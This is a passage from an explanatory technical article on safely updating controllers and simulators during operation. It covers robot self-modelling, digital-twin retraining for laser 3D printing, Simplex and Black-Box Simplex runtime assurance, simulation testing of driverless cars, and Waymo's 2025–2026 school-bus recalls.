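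The strategies carried over from the previous search also limit the damage from false alarms. If nothing important has changed, the new search still includes some good strategies, and the cat keeps using its current one in the meantime. In one experiment, though, false alarms still made the cat perform worse. The mouse's size, which had no effect on the game, changed every 50 episodes, while the conditions that mattered changed every 150. The monitor restarted the search each time the size changed, which left less time to learn.

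All these tests took place in simulated worlds. When *Combining Experience with Quantitative Models* was written, Grefenstette and Ramsey had two mobile robots but had not yet reported results from them. The simulated mouse changed only in ways that the monitor could measure and copy, so the right parameter settings could always make the learning module's simulator correct. A real mouse might start hiding under furniture, and changing the simulated mouse's speed or turning rate would not reproduce that behavior.

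A real robot may also lack the sensors to measure what has changed. Connecticut College's *Punctuated Anytime Learning* describes a version for simple robots, in which a separate computer does the learning and periodic tests on the actual robot show whether the simulator is still accurate.

### Inferring the robot's own body

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson at Cornell University demonstrated a real robot that built a simulator of its own body. It had four legs and eight motorised joints, with sensors for the angles of the joints and the tilt of the body. Its program started with the number of limb parts but not their arrangement. It worked as follows:

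1. The robot makes a random movement and records how its body tilts.
2. The program searches for 15 different models of the body that could explain the recorded tilt.
3. The program looks for a new movement for which these models predict very different tilts.
4. The robot makes that movement, and the program revises the models to fit all the results so far.
5. After 16 movements, the program evolves a gait in the most accurate model, and the robot tries it.

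Suppose one model has a short left leg and another has a short right leg. Moving the back legs might tilt both models by the same amount, so that movement would not help choose between them. Pushing down with the left leg would tilt them differently, so the real robot's tilt would be evidence against at least one. Scientific American quotes Bongard comparing the process to natural selection among the 15 models.

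To test whether choosing movements this way helped, the team compared it with two simpler methods that used random movements. Each method used 16 movements and about the same amount of computing. The team ran each one 30 times on the intact robot and 30 times after removing the lower part of a leg, which left 9.7 cm.

| How the program chose movements | Intact robot: runs that found the right arrangement of limbs | Damaged robot: average error in the leg's length |
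|---|---|---|
| At random, building models only at the end | 7 of 30 | 5.6 cm |
| At random, revising models after each movement | 8 of 30 | 4.6 cm |
| To make the models disagree | 13 of 30 | 2.2 cm |

Choosing informative movements clearly helped, but 17 of the 30 runs on the intact robot still produced a model with the wrong arrangement of limbs. The robot could not observe its own body to check which runs had succeeded, so the researchers used the model from the run in which the 15 candidates agreed most. Across the 30 runs, less agreement tended to go with larger errors, but the correlation was only 0.43, so strong agreement did not guarantee an accurate model.

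The program used the chosen model to evolve 30 gaits. Unlike 30 random gaits, these generally moved the real robot forward, though the distances differed somewhat from the predictions. The team thought friction partly caused the difference. After the robot lost part of a leg, the program revised its model and evolved a new gait that moved the robot forward again. According to Scientific American, the robot had moved rather like an inchworm before the damage and hobbled afterwards.

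Sixteen movements is few for this kind of problem. *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (Koos, Cully and Mouret, 2013) cites another four-legged robot that needed about 670 trials over two hours to adapt to a broken leg. Every trial on a damaged machine can make the damage worse. "You don't want an injured robot on Mars thrashing around in the sand," Bongard said in Machine Design's *Self-aware robot adapts to injury*.

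The damaged-leg experiment was easier than it might seem. At that stage the program kept the arrangement of limbs fixed and could change only their sizes, which suited an injury that shortened a leg. If a motor had failed instead, the program could only have looked for limb lengths that produced similar tilts, and a gait designed for a body with those lengths might not have worked.

Koos and colleagues also object that the program may use its few movements to improve parts of the model that do not matter for walking. They add that it has no protection against the reality gap, so even a model that describes the body correctly may produce a gait that fails on the floor.

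The T-Resilience algorithm keeps the simulator of the undamaged robot and applies the transferability approach to it. A gait that depends on a broken leg will work in the simulator but not on the floor, so the search learns to avoid such gaits. On a six-legged robot, this took 25 real tests and 20 minutes in total, and gave substantially better results than the alternatives tested, including Bongard's algorithm.

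### Correcting the predictions for each gait

In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) cut the recovery time to about a minute by doing most of the simulation before any damage occurred. Their six-legged robot had 18 motors. A search in the simulator produced a map of about 13,000 gaits, which differed in how much of the time each leg touched the ground. For each combination of leg-contact times, the map stored the fastest gait found. The search simulated 40 million gaits over about two weeks, but engineers need to run it only once for each robot design.

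The simulated speeds are only a starting guess. If the robot slows down, it tries a promising gait from the map and measures its real speed with an onboard camera. The result also changes the predictions for similar gaits. After one trial of gait A, if measurement noise is negligible, the prediction for gait B becomes

simulated speed of B + s × (measured speed of A − simulated speed of A)

where s is the similarity of the two gaits, from 0 for very different gaits to 1 for identical ones. With more trials, the calculation combines all the corrections and also keeps track of how uncertain each prediction is.

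Suppose gait A should reach 0.30 metres per second, but a leg is broken and it reaches only 0.10. Gait B has a simulated speed of 0.28 and a similarity of 0.5 to A, so its predicted speed falls to 0.18. Gait C uses the legs quite differently, so its predicted speed stays at 0.25 and it becomes the better choice for the next trial. The robot stops searching once it measures a gait at more than 90% of the highest speed it still predicts for any gait, so it would stop if C reached 0.24.

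Cully and colleagues tested the robot with one leg shortened, unpowered or missing, and with two legs missing. It typically needed eight trials and 66 seconds to find a new gait. The new gaits had median speeds of 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second, depending on the damage. A standard hand-designed gait reached only 0.03 to 0.05 metres per second on the damaged robot. In other experiments, a similar search without the map failed to find working gaits.

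This method doesn't identify the damage. That helps when nobody thought to include the fault in the simulator, because a gait that doesn't need the broken part can still work well. But the corrections apply only to the task the robot has been practising. An accurate model of the damaged body could also help to plan a turn or a climb, while a corrected table of walking speeds is little help with either. The robot also has to try unfamiliar gaits while damaged, which is riskier near a cliff edge than in a laboratory.

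### Updating a copy of the digital twin

Some machines have to keep running while their simulator changes, unlike a robot that can pause between trials. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for a type of 3D printing in which a laser melts metal to build a part layer by layer. The digital twin is a neural network that predicts the temperature and depth of the molten pool under the laser for the next 50 time steps. The controller uses these predictions to plan the laser's power, applies only the first step of the plan, and plans again 35.5 milliseconds later.

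The network can become inaccurate if, for example, a new batch of metal melts at a different temperature. To detect this, the monitor calculates after each measurement how the network's last layer would have to change to predict that measurement better. These calculated changes vary around a steady average in normal operation, and that average shifts when the metal changes.

The monitor smooths out the random variation by updating a running average z at each step:

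z(t) = 0.02·s(t) + 0.98·z(t−1)

where s(t) is the latest suggested change. If the suggested changes suddenly shift to a new average, z moves about 64% of the way there in 50 steps. The monitor raises an alarm when z is unusually far from its normal value, judging by data from 6,000 steps of normal printing.

After an alarm, the original network, or live model, continues to guide the laser while the system prepares a replacement:

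1. The system waits 50 steps, then collects 300 new measurements.
2. It uses them to retrain an idle copy of the network. Most of the copy stays fixed, and the training adjusts only 7,476 added parameters, compared with almost 800,000 in the original network.
3. It collects another 50 measurements and compares the two models' predictions for them.
4. If the copy's errors are smaller on average, and the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level, the copy becomes the live model. Otherwise, the training continues with more data. After three failed attempts in a row, the system can stop and ask for human help.
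5. After a replacement, the monitor uses 700 more steps to learn what is normal for the new model.

The update needs this check because changing the model changes how the laser behaves, just as editing the controller would. The 300 measurements cover only about 11 seconds of printing, during which the laser travels about two sides of the 40 mm test square. A network that fits these measurements too closely may do worse at the next corner or on the next layer. The Hitomi satellite made a similar correction during operation when it estimated its gyroscope's offset, and it acted on a false value without an adequate check.

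Working on a copy keeps a failed update from reaching the laser. It also allows a fair comparison, because both models can predict the same measurements, much as in a shadow run. The drawback is that steps 1 to 3 take at least 14 seconds, during which the printer relies on a model whose inaccuracy the monitor has already detected.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on a ten-layer print. Partway through, they gradually changed the steel's properties to those of a mixture containing 7.3% of another steel. The monitor raised the alarm 239 steps (about eight seconds) later. The table compares their method with a model that never changed and one that retrained at every step without validation. The temperature and depth results come from separate runs, and only the depth run had a depth limit.

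| Method | Average temperature error | Time steps with the pool too deep |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 56.5 K | 46% |
| Update at every step | 43.3 K | 18% |
| Update after an alarm, then validate | 34.7 K | 15.5% |

Updating at every step made the laser's control unstable even before the steel changed, with large overshoots at the start of new layers. Updating a validated copy worked better, but the pool was still too deep about three times as often as the 5% the controller was designed to allow. The "real" printer in this test was also a physics simulation, so the results do not show how well the method works with faulty sensors or effects the simulation leaves out.

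The benefit of the validation step is less clear than the table suggests, because the methods differ in several ways. The researchers tested it separately in a simpler simulated system, running each version 30 times. Validation usually made little difference to prediction accuracy. It helped most when training could change the whole network, where it made control more consistent. In the same tests, some methods that updated at every step controlled the system better overall because they did not have to wait for a new batch of data. Validation is therefore more useful for protecting against an occasional bad update than for improving average performance.

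It also tests the model's predictions, not the control that results from them. Singh's experiments with walking robots showed that a network can predict motion more accurately and still produce worse controllers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but testing the control directly would require using the new model on the printer before knowing whether it was safe.

### When a better fit leaves the fault in place

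At step 4,871, long after the steel had stopped changing, the printer's monitor raised another alarm. Chen and colleagues attribute it to the rising nozzle, which had moved the process outside the conditions covered by the last update. The monitor cannot distinguish this from a change in the metal, because both make the predictions worse. Retraining improved the predictions in both cases, but an operator might want to stop the print for a bad batch of metal and not for a nozzle at an unfamiliar height.

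A wrong explanation can be more dangerous when engineers use the corrected simulator to approve a new controller. Suppose the simulator of the dish antenna has one adjustable parameter, b, for how far the dish turns compared with the controller's order:

x(k+1) = x(k) − b·g·x(k)

The simulator starts with b = 1. Readings from the real dish arrive one step late, so the old gain of 0.3 reduces the error faster than the simulator predicts. The monitor has no parameter for the delay, so it adjusts b instead. The best fit to the first five steps is b = 1.22, as if the motor turned the dish 22% too far.

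This correction cuts the largest prediction error at the old gain from 0.17 to 0.09 degree. It would do about as well on new data from the same gain, so it would probably pass a validation test like the printer's. But at the engineer's proposed gain of 1.2, the corrected simulator predicts that the dish's error will change sign and shrink to 0.47 of its previous size at each step. The proposal therefore passes the simulation check again, even though the swings would still grow on the real dish.

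Adding a delay to the model would make the right correction possible, but the monitor would still have to choose it. With noisy measurements, a few steps at the old gain might fit either an overpowered motor or late readings. The engineer could then do what Bongard's robot did and choose a test for which the two explanations predict different results. At a gain of 0.6, the model with the overpowered motor predicts that the error will shrink without changing sign, while the model with the delay predicts that the dish will swing past its target to −0.44 degrees. Both predictions stay within the 1-degree limit, so the test is reasonably safe if either model is right. A gain of 1.2 would show the difference more clearly, but it would swing the dish to −1.4 degrees if the readings are late.

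## Changing a running controller with a fallback in place

Testing a gain of 0.6 on the real dish is less risky if the old gain can take over before anything breaks. The Simplex architecture is a general method for doing this when upgrading a running system. An untrusted new controller runs the plant while a trusted old one stands by, and a decision rule switches to the old one before recovery becomes impossible.

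In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995), Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi describe the kind of problem their architecture was meant to solve. A factory's researchers had found a way to improve its product and demonstrated it on a pilot plant. The line manager refused to install the change because the last attempt to modify the control program had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars.

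The usual protection against computer failure was to run several copies of a program and follow the majority. This doesn't work well for upgrades. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the others outvote them, and even an excellent new version has no effect. If they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

Simplex lets its two controllers issue different commands, without a vote between them, as long as the plant stays within its safety limits. A new controller first runs on live data while its output is monitored but not used, and it takes over once that output has settled. In one demonstration, audience members rewrote the program that was balancing an upright pendulum. They could insert any bug they liked, and the pendulum was still controlled at least as well as before. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh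 and colleagues, 1998) applies the method to a process used in making semiconductors.

### The recoverable region

The *recoverable region* is the set of states from which the old controller can still keep the plant safe. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions for it. No state in the region may break a safety requirement, and from any state in the region, the old controller must keep the plant inside it.

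Suppose a car's old controller does nothing but brake, at 5 metres per second squared. At a speed of v metres per second, the car can stop within v²/10 metres, so it needs 40 metres at 20 metres per second. The car is now 52 metres from a stationary obstacle. Every half second, the decision rule calculates where each proposed command would leave the car.

| New controller's command | Distance left after half a second | Speed | Braking distance | Decision |
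|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 42 m | 20 m/s | 40 m | Allow |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 41.75 m | 21 m/s | 44.1 m | Brake instead |

If the new controller holds its speed and then proposes to hold it again, the second hold would leave the car 32 metres from the obstacle, too close to stop. The old controller therefore brakes at 42 metres, and the car stops 2 metres short of the obstacle.

Switching to the fallback too early is also a problem. Designers of the F-16's automatic ground-avoidance system studied when pilots would pull out of a dive themselves. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the designers concluded that pilots would not consider a takeover a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to pull up. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off.

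For complicated plants, engineers usually can't calculate the recoverable region exactly, so they use a smaller one that they can prove safe. This causes unnecessary switches to the old controller. In a simple example from Maderbacher and colleagues, a quantity must stay between −3 and 8, but the first proof covers only −1 to 2. Their system enlarges the region during operation. When the new controller would move the quantity outside it, the system checks whether the old controller could recover from there. One such check extends the region to 4. The old controller would fail from 6, so the system adds commands to correct it, and the region eventually reaches 8.

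### Black-Box Simplex

The original Simplex depends on a proof that the old controller is safe throughout the recoverable region. This is hard to prove for neural networks and for controllers that solve an optimisation problem at every step. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) avoids the need for such a proof by checking a specific fallback plan at each step. The fallback is a stored sequence of commands that has already passed a simulation check.

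1. The new controller proposes one command.
2. A second controller adds further commands, which should bring the plant to a state that is easy to keep safe, such as a car parked at the roadside.
3. The decision module simulates the whole sequence from the plant's present state. The sequence passes if it never breaks a safety requirement and the plant would stay safe if its last command were repeated forever.
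4. If the sequence passes, the module stores it in place of the old one. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the module keeps the old one.
5. The module sends the first command of the stored sequence to the plant and removes it from the sequence. The process then starts again.

In the car example, the first sequence is "hold speed for half a second, brake to a stop, stay stopped". It passes at 52 metres, so the module stores it and the car holds its speed. At 42 metres the same proposal fails, so the module continues with the stored sequence, whose next command is to brake.

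The second controller can be as unreliable as the first. If it produces a bad plan, the module rejects the plan and the controller stops controlling the plant for a while, but the plant stays safe.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the stored sequence is safe from the plant's current state. The module either keeps it or replaces it with another sequence that is also safe from that state. It then runs the first command, and the remaining commands are safe from the resulting state. So if the initial sequence is safe, the stored sequence remains safe and the plant is safe at every step.

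This argument assumes nothing about either controller, but it does depend on other assumptions. Someone must supply the first safe sequence, which is easy for a parked car, because it can stay parked, but harder for an aircraft already in flight. The model must be accurate, or its errors must stay within a known bound that the check allows for. The module must also issue a command on time at every step. If a check is slow, the module can safely abandon it and use the stored sequence, but if the checks are always slow, the car will stop and stay where it is.

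The safety proof would also hold for a module that rejected every proposal. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove conditions under which the new controller always keeps control. Each of its commands must leave some safe continuation, the second controller must always find one, and the module must accept every safe sequence. Real components will miss some safe sequences, causing false rejections.

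### Why one rollout may not be enough

The car's check assumed a speed of exactly 20 metres per second and perfectly known brakes. With those figures, holding speed for half a second and then braking takes 50 metres, just short of the obstacle at 52. If the true speed is between 19.5 and 20.5, and the brakes slow the car by between 4.5 and 5.5 metres per second squared, the car could stop anywhere between 44 and 57 metres ahead. A single rollout with the average values passes, even though some possible outcomes are collisions.

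A *reachable set* contains all the states that could occur, given the uncertainty in the starting state, the model and outside disturbances. The check passes only if the whole set is safe. For the car, checking the highest speed with the weakest brakes is enough. In more complicated plants, the worst combination may not be obvious, and even thousands of random rollouts could miss it. Programs therefore calculate a simpler shape that is guaranteed to contain every reachable state.

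Mehmood and colleagues did this for a group of seven simulated robots, described by 28 variables. The calculation took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop. The robots' dynamics were linear, and the calculation is much harder for large nonlinear systems such as groups of aircraft.

The simpler shape is usually larger than the true set, so it causes some false rejections. The shape also tends to grow as the check looks further ahead, because a stored sequence is fixed in advance and doesn't correct errors.

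The error bound has to cover faults that nobody has thought of, but a very wide bound makes the check useless. For the dish, the missing delay produced an error of 1.44 degrees by step 2. With metal stops at 1.3 degrees on either side, a check that allowed for errors that large would reject every command, including those of the old gain.

### Robots and aircraft crossing a circle

In the first of the paper's two case studies, simulated robots started around a circle with a radius of 10 units and had to reach the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 units apart. The researchers deliberately made both controllers unreliable by cutting short the calculations that planned the robots' movements.

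With seven robots, the second controller produced a plan at step 11 in which two paths crossed. The module rejected it, and the robots followed the stored sequence safely out of the circle. With twelve robots, the module rejected proposals ten times and returned control to the new controller whenever a later proposal passed. All twelve reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

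The second study used simulated F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle at 807 feet per second. The new controller sent each aircraft straight across the circle. The second controller used neural networks based on a collision-avoidance system for drones, which most earlier studies had tested with only two aircraft. At the start, the stored sequence was for every aircraft to fly in clockwise circles forever.

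The table compares Black-Box Simplex with using the neural networks directly. The module required a separation of 1,500 feet, three times the distance that counts as a near mid-air collision.

| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

The networks alone kept four aircraft safe but made them take much larger detours. With 15 aircraft, the checked commands produced a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

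These results are impressive for controllers that could not be trusted on their own, but the study had no reality gap because the aircraft and the checks used the same flight model. A separation of 1,500.5 feet meets the requirement with only half a foot to spare, although the requirement itself includes a generous margin.

Computing time could also be a problem. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, and the module made a decision every two seconds. If one processor simulated all 15 aircraft in turn, it could cover only about seven seconds of flight for each before the next decision. That is probably too short for an escape plan with a long turn, so a real system would need several processors or a faster model.

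### Checking a command or a whole controller

The check in Black-Box Simplex starts from the plant's current state, so engineers don't have to guess which conditions the new controller will meet or repeat the verification whenever they change the controller. This suits controllers that keep learning during operation.

Checking commands one at a time can keep each one safe and still leave the controller as a whole useless. Suppose the dish has stops at 1.3 degrees, and a decision rule that accounts for the delay supervises the new gain of 1.2. The rule uses the old gain for any step at which the new one would make a collision unavoidable. If the dish starts from the same position as before, the old gain takes over at steps 2, 16 and 28. The dish never hits a stop, but between takeovers its swings grow to more than 1 degree, so it would rarely point at the satellite.

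A simulation with the same model would have rejected the new gain before the dish moved. It could also have run for hours on a large computer, tried many starting states and compared the new gain with alternatives. An onboard check has only a fraction of a second, so it can rarely do any of this.

### Verifying controllers when conditions change

Some systems verify a whole controller again during operation when conditions move outside the range it was designed for. *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, April 2026) presents one version, called SAVE, with a simplified example of an autonomous ship.

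Before the ship sails, engineers divide the conditions it may meet into situations, such as "no large vessels, many small ones, short time to collision". They use test data to estimate the probability of moving from each situation to every other one, or to a failure. A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates the chance of failure within the next 50 situations.

At sea, the system updates these probabilities with new observations and repeats the calculation. If several controllers are available, it looks for one that meets the requirements and is least likely to take the ship outside its design range. If the current controller no longer meets the requirements, the system finds the most dangerous situation and marks it as one in which the ship must stop. It then recalculates and, if necessary, marks another.

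Random disturbances changed the probabilities in 20 test variants. A fixed controller broke at least one requirement in every variant. SAVE met the requirements in 14 of them by excluding up to four situations.

But the requirements were very loose. The chance of having too little time to react had to be below 99%, and the chance of a near-collision below 95%. If the risk were the same in every situation, a ship could have almost a 6% chance of a near-collision in each one and still pass. The 14 successes show that the method can find a controller that meets a stated limit, but they don't show that the ship was safe.

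The calculation also assumes that the fallback works. In the model, a ship in any situation marked as a stopping place stays there forever and cannot fail. A real ship takes time to stop, and another vessel may hit it afterwards. Vázquez and colleagues plan to test the method on a fuller maritime simulation, including emergency stops.

### Can a fallback replace prior simulation?

If Simplex keeps the plant safe whatever the new controller does, there may be less need to simulate that controller first. The Robotarium, a laboratory that lets people control small robots over the internet, comes close to skipping this step. Verifying every program that users submit would take far too long, so a filter changes any command that would make robots collide, as Hobbs and colleagues explain. This is sensible for small robots in an indoor arena, where a failed experiment does little harm and stopping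 is usually safe.

The argument for relying on a fallback is much less convincing for systems that have no safe fallback in some conditions. The F-16's ground-avoidance system does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly, because its usual manoeuvre could be dangerous or unwanted. If a new flight controller failed only during landing, the system would not intervene.

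In other cases a fallback exists but cannot act soon enough. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 30 metres ahead of the car. At 20 metres per second the car needs 40 metres to brake, so it is already outside the recoverable region. The decision rule did not intervene earlier because its model contained no pedestrian. Simulating the new controller on streets with parked vans could have shown that it drove too fast. At 15 metres per second, the car could have stopped within the 30 metres, including half a second to react.

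The fallback can also be faulty, as Hitomi's safe mode was, and an update to the main controller can make the monitor less effective. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can also change how the plant responds, so that the original Simplex design no longer works. If the car's brakes lose half their force, its braking distance at 20 metres per second doubles to 80 metres, but the decision rule still lets it come within 40 metres.

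Even a very good fallback becomes risky if the system uses it often. If it fails once in every 1,000 takeovers, a new controller that triggers one takeover a year has a 0.1% chance of causing an accident that year, while one that triggers a takeover every day has a chance of about 31%. Hobbs and colleagues argue that a fallback should add to engineers' confidence in the main controller and cannot replace it.

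Before changing the controller, engineers can use simulation to estimate how often the fallback would have to take over from the new one. They can also simulate the takeovers, with late sensor readings, weak brakes or a failure at a difficult moment. If the fallback fails in some of these simulations, they can fix it while the old controller is still running the system.

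## Driverless car updates, road monitoring and the 2026 UN rules

A driverless car can usually brake if something goes wrong, but its makers still try to find bad updates before they reach the road. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, tests in simulation, on a closed course and on public roads, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). Simulation lets engineers test a new driving program on thousands of difficult moments from past drives and on invented variations of them.

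### Replaying a recorded drive

The simplest method is to replay a car's log, which records what its sensors detected and how everything around it moved. Engineers let the new program steer a simulated car through the recorded scene while the other road users repeat their original movements. The scenes are real, so they include odd events that nobody would have thought to invent.

A replay becomes unreliable once the new program acts differently from the recorded one, because the other road users cannot respond to the change. Suppose a car was driving at 10 metres per second with another car 15 metres behind it at the same speed. The old program didn't slow down, but the new one brakes at 5 metres per second squared for a pedestrian and stops after two seconds and 10 metres. The replayed car behind keeps going and hits it half a second later. A real driver would probably have braked, so this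 is likely to be a false rejection.

Replays can also cause false acceptances. If the old program signalled early and a driver in the next lane made room, the replayed driver will make room even for a new program that doesn't signal.

The sensor data have a similar problem. If the simulated car is two metres to the left of where the recorded car was, the recorded camera images show the wrong view. Waymo (2026) can now generate the missing data with the Waymo World Model, a learned simulator built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. In one demonstration, the simulation follows a real event and then switches to generated data for the cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The simulated car swerves to avoid a vehicle driving the wrong way.

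Generated images must affect the driving program as real ones would, and looking realistic to people does not guarantee this. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) tested this for another learned simulator. Replacing the original images with generated ones moved the program's planned position four seconds ahead by a median of 0.15 metres and left its decision to go or stop unchanged in 99.0% of frames. The recorded human drives also got through all 90 test events in the simulator without a failure.

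These are good results, but both checks follow the recorded drives, where the simulator has the most information. They provide less evidence about what happens after a new program leaves the recorded path. The other road users still follow their logs in this simulator, and each run starts 1.2 seconds before the event. The late start leaves little time for the simulation to drift from reality, but it also gives a cautious program no credit for slowing down earlier.

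Two other experiments show that the way a simulator draws a scene can change the test result. In *RECAST* (2026), one driving program encountered another vehicle that cut in, approached head-on or stood still. The outcome varied with the method used to draw that vehicle, although its movements were the same. *Cam2Sim* (2026) compared ordinary computer graphics with images reconstructed from a real scene. The driving program failed all three runs with the ordinary graphics and completed all three with the reconstructed images. The test was small and preliminary, but an engineer using only the ordinary graphics might have rejected a program that worked.

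### Road users that react

Engineers can get past the limits of replay by giving the simulated road users their own controllers. Some simulators use fixed rules, such as slowing down when the gap to the car ahead shrinks. This would prevent the false collision in the braking example, but the simulation won't include human errors, such as looking at a phone or misjudging a gap, unless somebody programs them in.

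Other simulators use models that learn from recorded traffic. Developers often score these models by how closely they predict recorded positions. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that such scores correlate poorly with how well the models work in a simulation that reacts to their output. A small error in one step changes the situation in the next, so errors can build up, and a comparison with a fixed recording doesn't show this.

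Waymo runs a public benchmark called the Open Sim Agents Challenge. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) explains that each model simulates a scene several times, and the benchmark estimates how probable the real behaviour was among the simulated outcomes. It does this for nine measures of realism, including how vehicles move and how they behave around each other. A real outcome with estimated probability p receives a penalty of −ln(p). For example, the penalty is 0.69 if half the simulated drivers slow down at a junction as the real driver did, and 4.6 if only one in 100 does.

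A low penalty means that the simulated drivers behave like the people in the logs. It doesn't show how people would react to a car that does something no car in the logs has done. The penalty can also be low when the simulation gets rare reckless behaviour wrong, because such behaviour has little effect on an average score.

Finally, engineers can run the current version and the new one through the same scenes and compare the results. The new version can fail fewer scenes overall and still introduce a serious problem. For example, if the current version fails 40 scenes out of 10,000 and the new one fails 30, the new version may have fixed 22 of the old failures and introduced 12 others. Those 12 deserve the closest attention because they may share a cause that will affect the whole fleet on the day of the update.

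### How an update made cars pass school buses

Waymo's software release of August 20, 2025 introduced a fault of this kind. Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Some Waymo cars stopped or slowed, then drove on while the arm was still out.

Waymo described the cause in a recall filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The release changed how the program predicted other road users' intentions. An older feature kept the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a stopped bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, so it drove past to clear the way. The older feature had not caused this behaviour before the predictions changed.

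Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. On September 22, Waymo's road monitoring detected the first known case, in which a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then kept going. That day in Atlanta, a Waymo drove around the front of a stopped bus near children getting off, which may have been the same incident. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 because of a media report about Atlanta (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought there had probably been other cases.

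Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while studying a rise in such incidents. On October 30, a company safety committee decided to release a fix without waiting for the next scheduled update. The fix prioritized staying stopped for the bus over keeping out of its way. Waymo installed it in stages between November 5 and 17, and in December it formally recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles.

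The filing describes the testing of the fix only as "successful validation" and doesn't discuss how Waymo had tested the August release. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for every relevant test and simulation, the criteria Waymo had used to judge the results, and the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. The number of encounters is needed to turn a count of violations into a failure rate.

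A plain replay could probably have exposed the August fault if the test scenes had included enough school buses. If the old program waits in the log for the stop arm to retract and the new program drives off early, the new program has made a mistake whatever the bus does next. The check would also have needed a requirement about stop arms. Waymo reported no collisions from this behaviour, so a check that counted only simulated collisions might have passed the update.

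### Did the fix work?

The Austin school district in Texas recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars that autumn. In a letter published by NHTSA, the district complained that five had occurred after Waymo wrote on November 5 that software updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because the rollout began that day and some cars may still have had the old version. Waymo believed the update made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

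Waymo also tested two cars with seven real buses from different manufacturers in a four-hour session, a school official told School Transportation News. Two or three more violations occurred afterwards. A few hours in a parking lot could establish that the cars recognised each type of bus, but would be unlikely to reproduce the morning traffic around a school.

An incident in Austin on January 12, 2026 shows what such tests can miss. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that a Waymo car correctly stopped for the bus, then queried a remote assistant about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hit.

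This encounter would have counted as a success in a simulation where the assistant always answered correctly. To find the problem in advance, Waymo would have had to simulate wrong answers too, or measure how often its assistants made mistakes. The assistants' error rate matters more if an update makes cars stop and ask for help more often.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified occurred after Waymo said the fix was fully installed. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

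Neither fact shows whether the fix worked. The faulty version was in wide use for only about two months, so most incidents could fall after the fix even if it had greatly reduced their rate. Suppose the cars drove the same distance each month and NHTSA counted incidents over two school months before the fix and eight after it. If the fix cut the monthly rate by 70%, there would still be 20% more incidents after it than before. Waymo's figure is also inconclusive because the period includes the summer holidays and not every violation leads to a citation.

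Austin's schools reported thousands of stop-arm violations that school year, the vast majority by human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet. But people also drive far more of the cars in Austin, so a fair safety comparison with driverless cars requires the rate of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus.

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher, concluded that the recall had not fully fixed the problem (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). That seems right about the service as a whole, because Waymo's cars kept passing school buses, but the January incident had a different immediate cause from the one Waymo had fixed.

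When a fix is uncertain, an operator can restrict where and when the cars drive. The Austin district wanted Waymo to stop operating near schools at pick-up and drop-off times. For a separate fault involving flooded roads, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by April 20, 2026, while engineers worked on a permanent remedy, according to NHTSA (2026). Such restrictions mean the company loses some journeys, but they don't depend on new driving software working as intended.

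New faults keep appearing on the road. In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after some entered closed freeway lanes and some failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

### When a better driver weakens the safety monitor

The August release disrupted an older feature that Waymo had apparently left unchanged. A similar interaction can affect a separate safety monitor. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) describes an experiment with a simulated car in which further training made the controller safer when it drove alone but made the car as a whole less safe.

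The controller was a neural network that learned to drive by trial and error. The monitor, which used no machine learning, tracked nearby objects with lidar, estimated their speed, and braked if the car was about to get too close to one to stop in time. This design is much like Simplex, with emergency braking as the trusted fallback.

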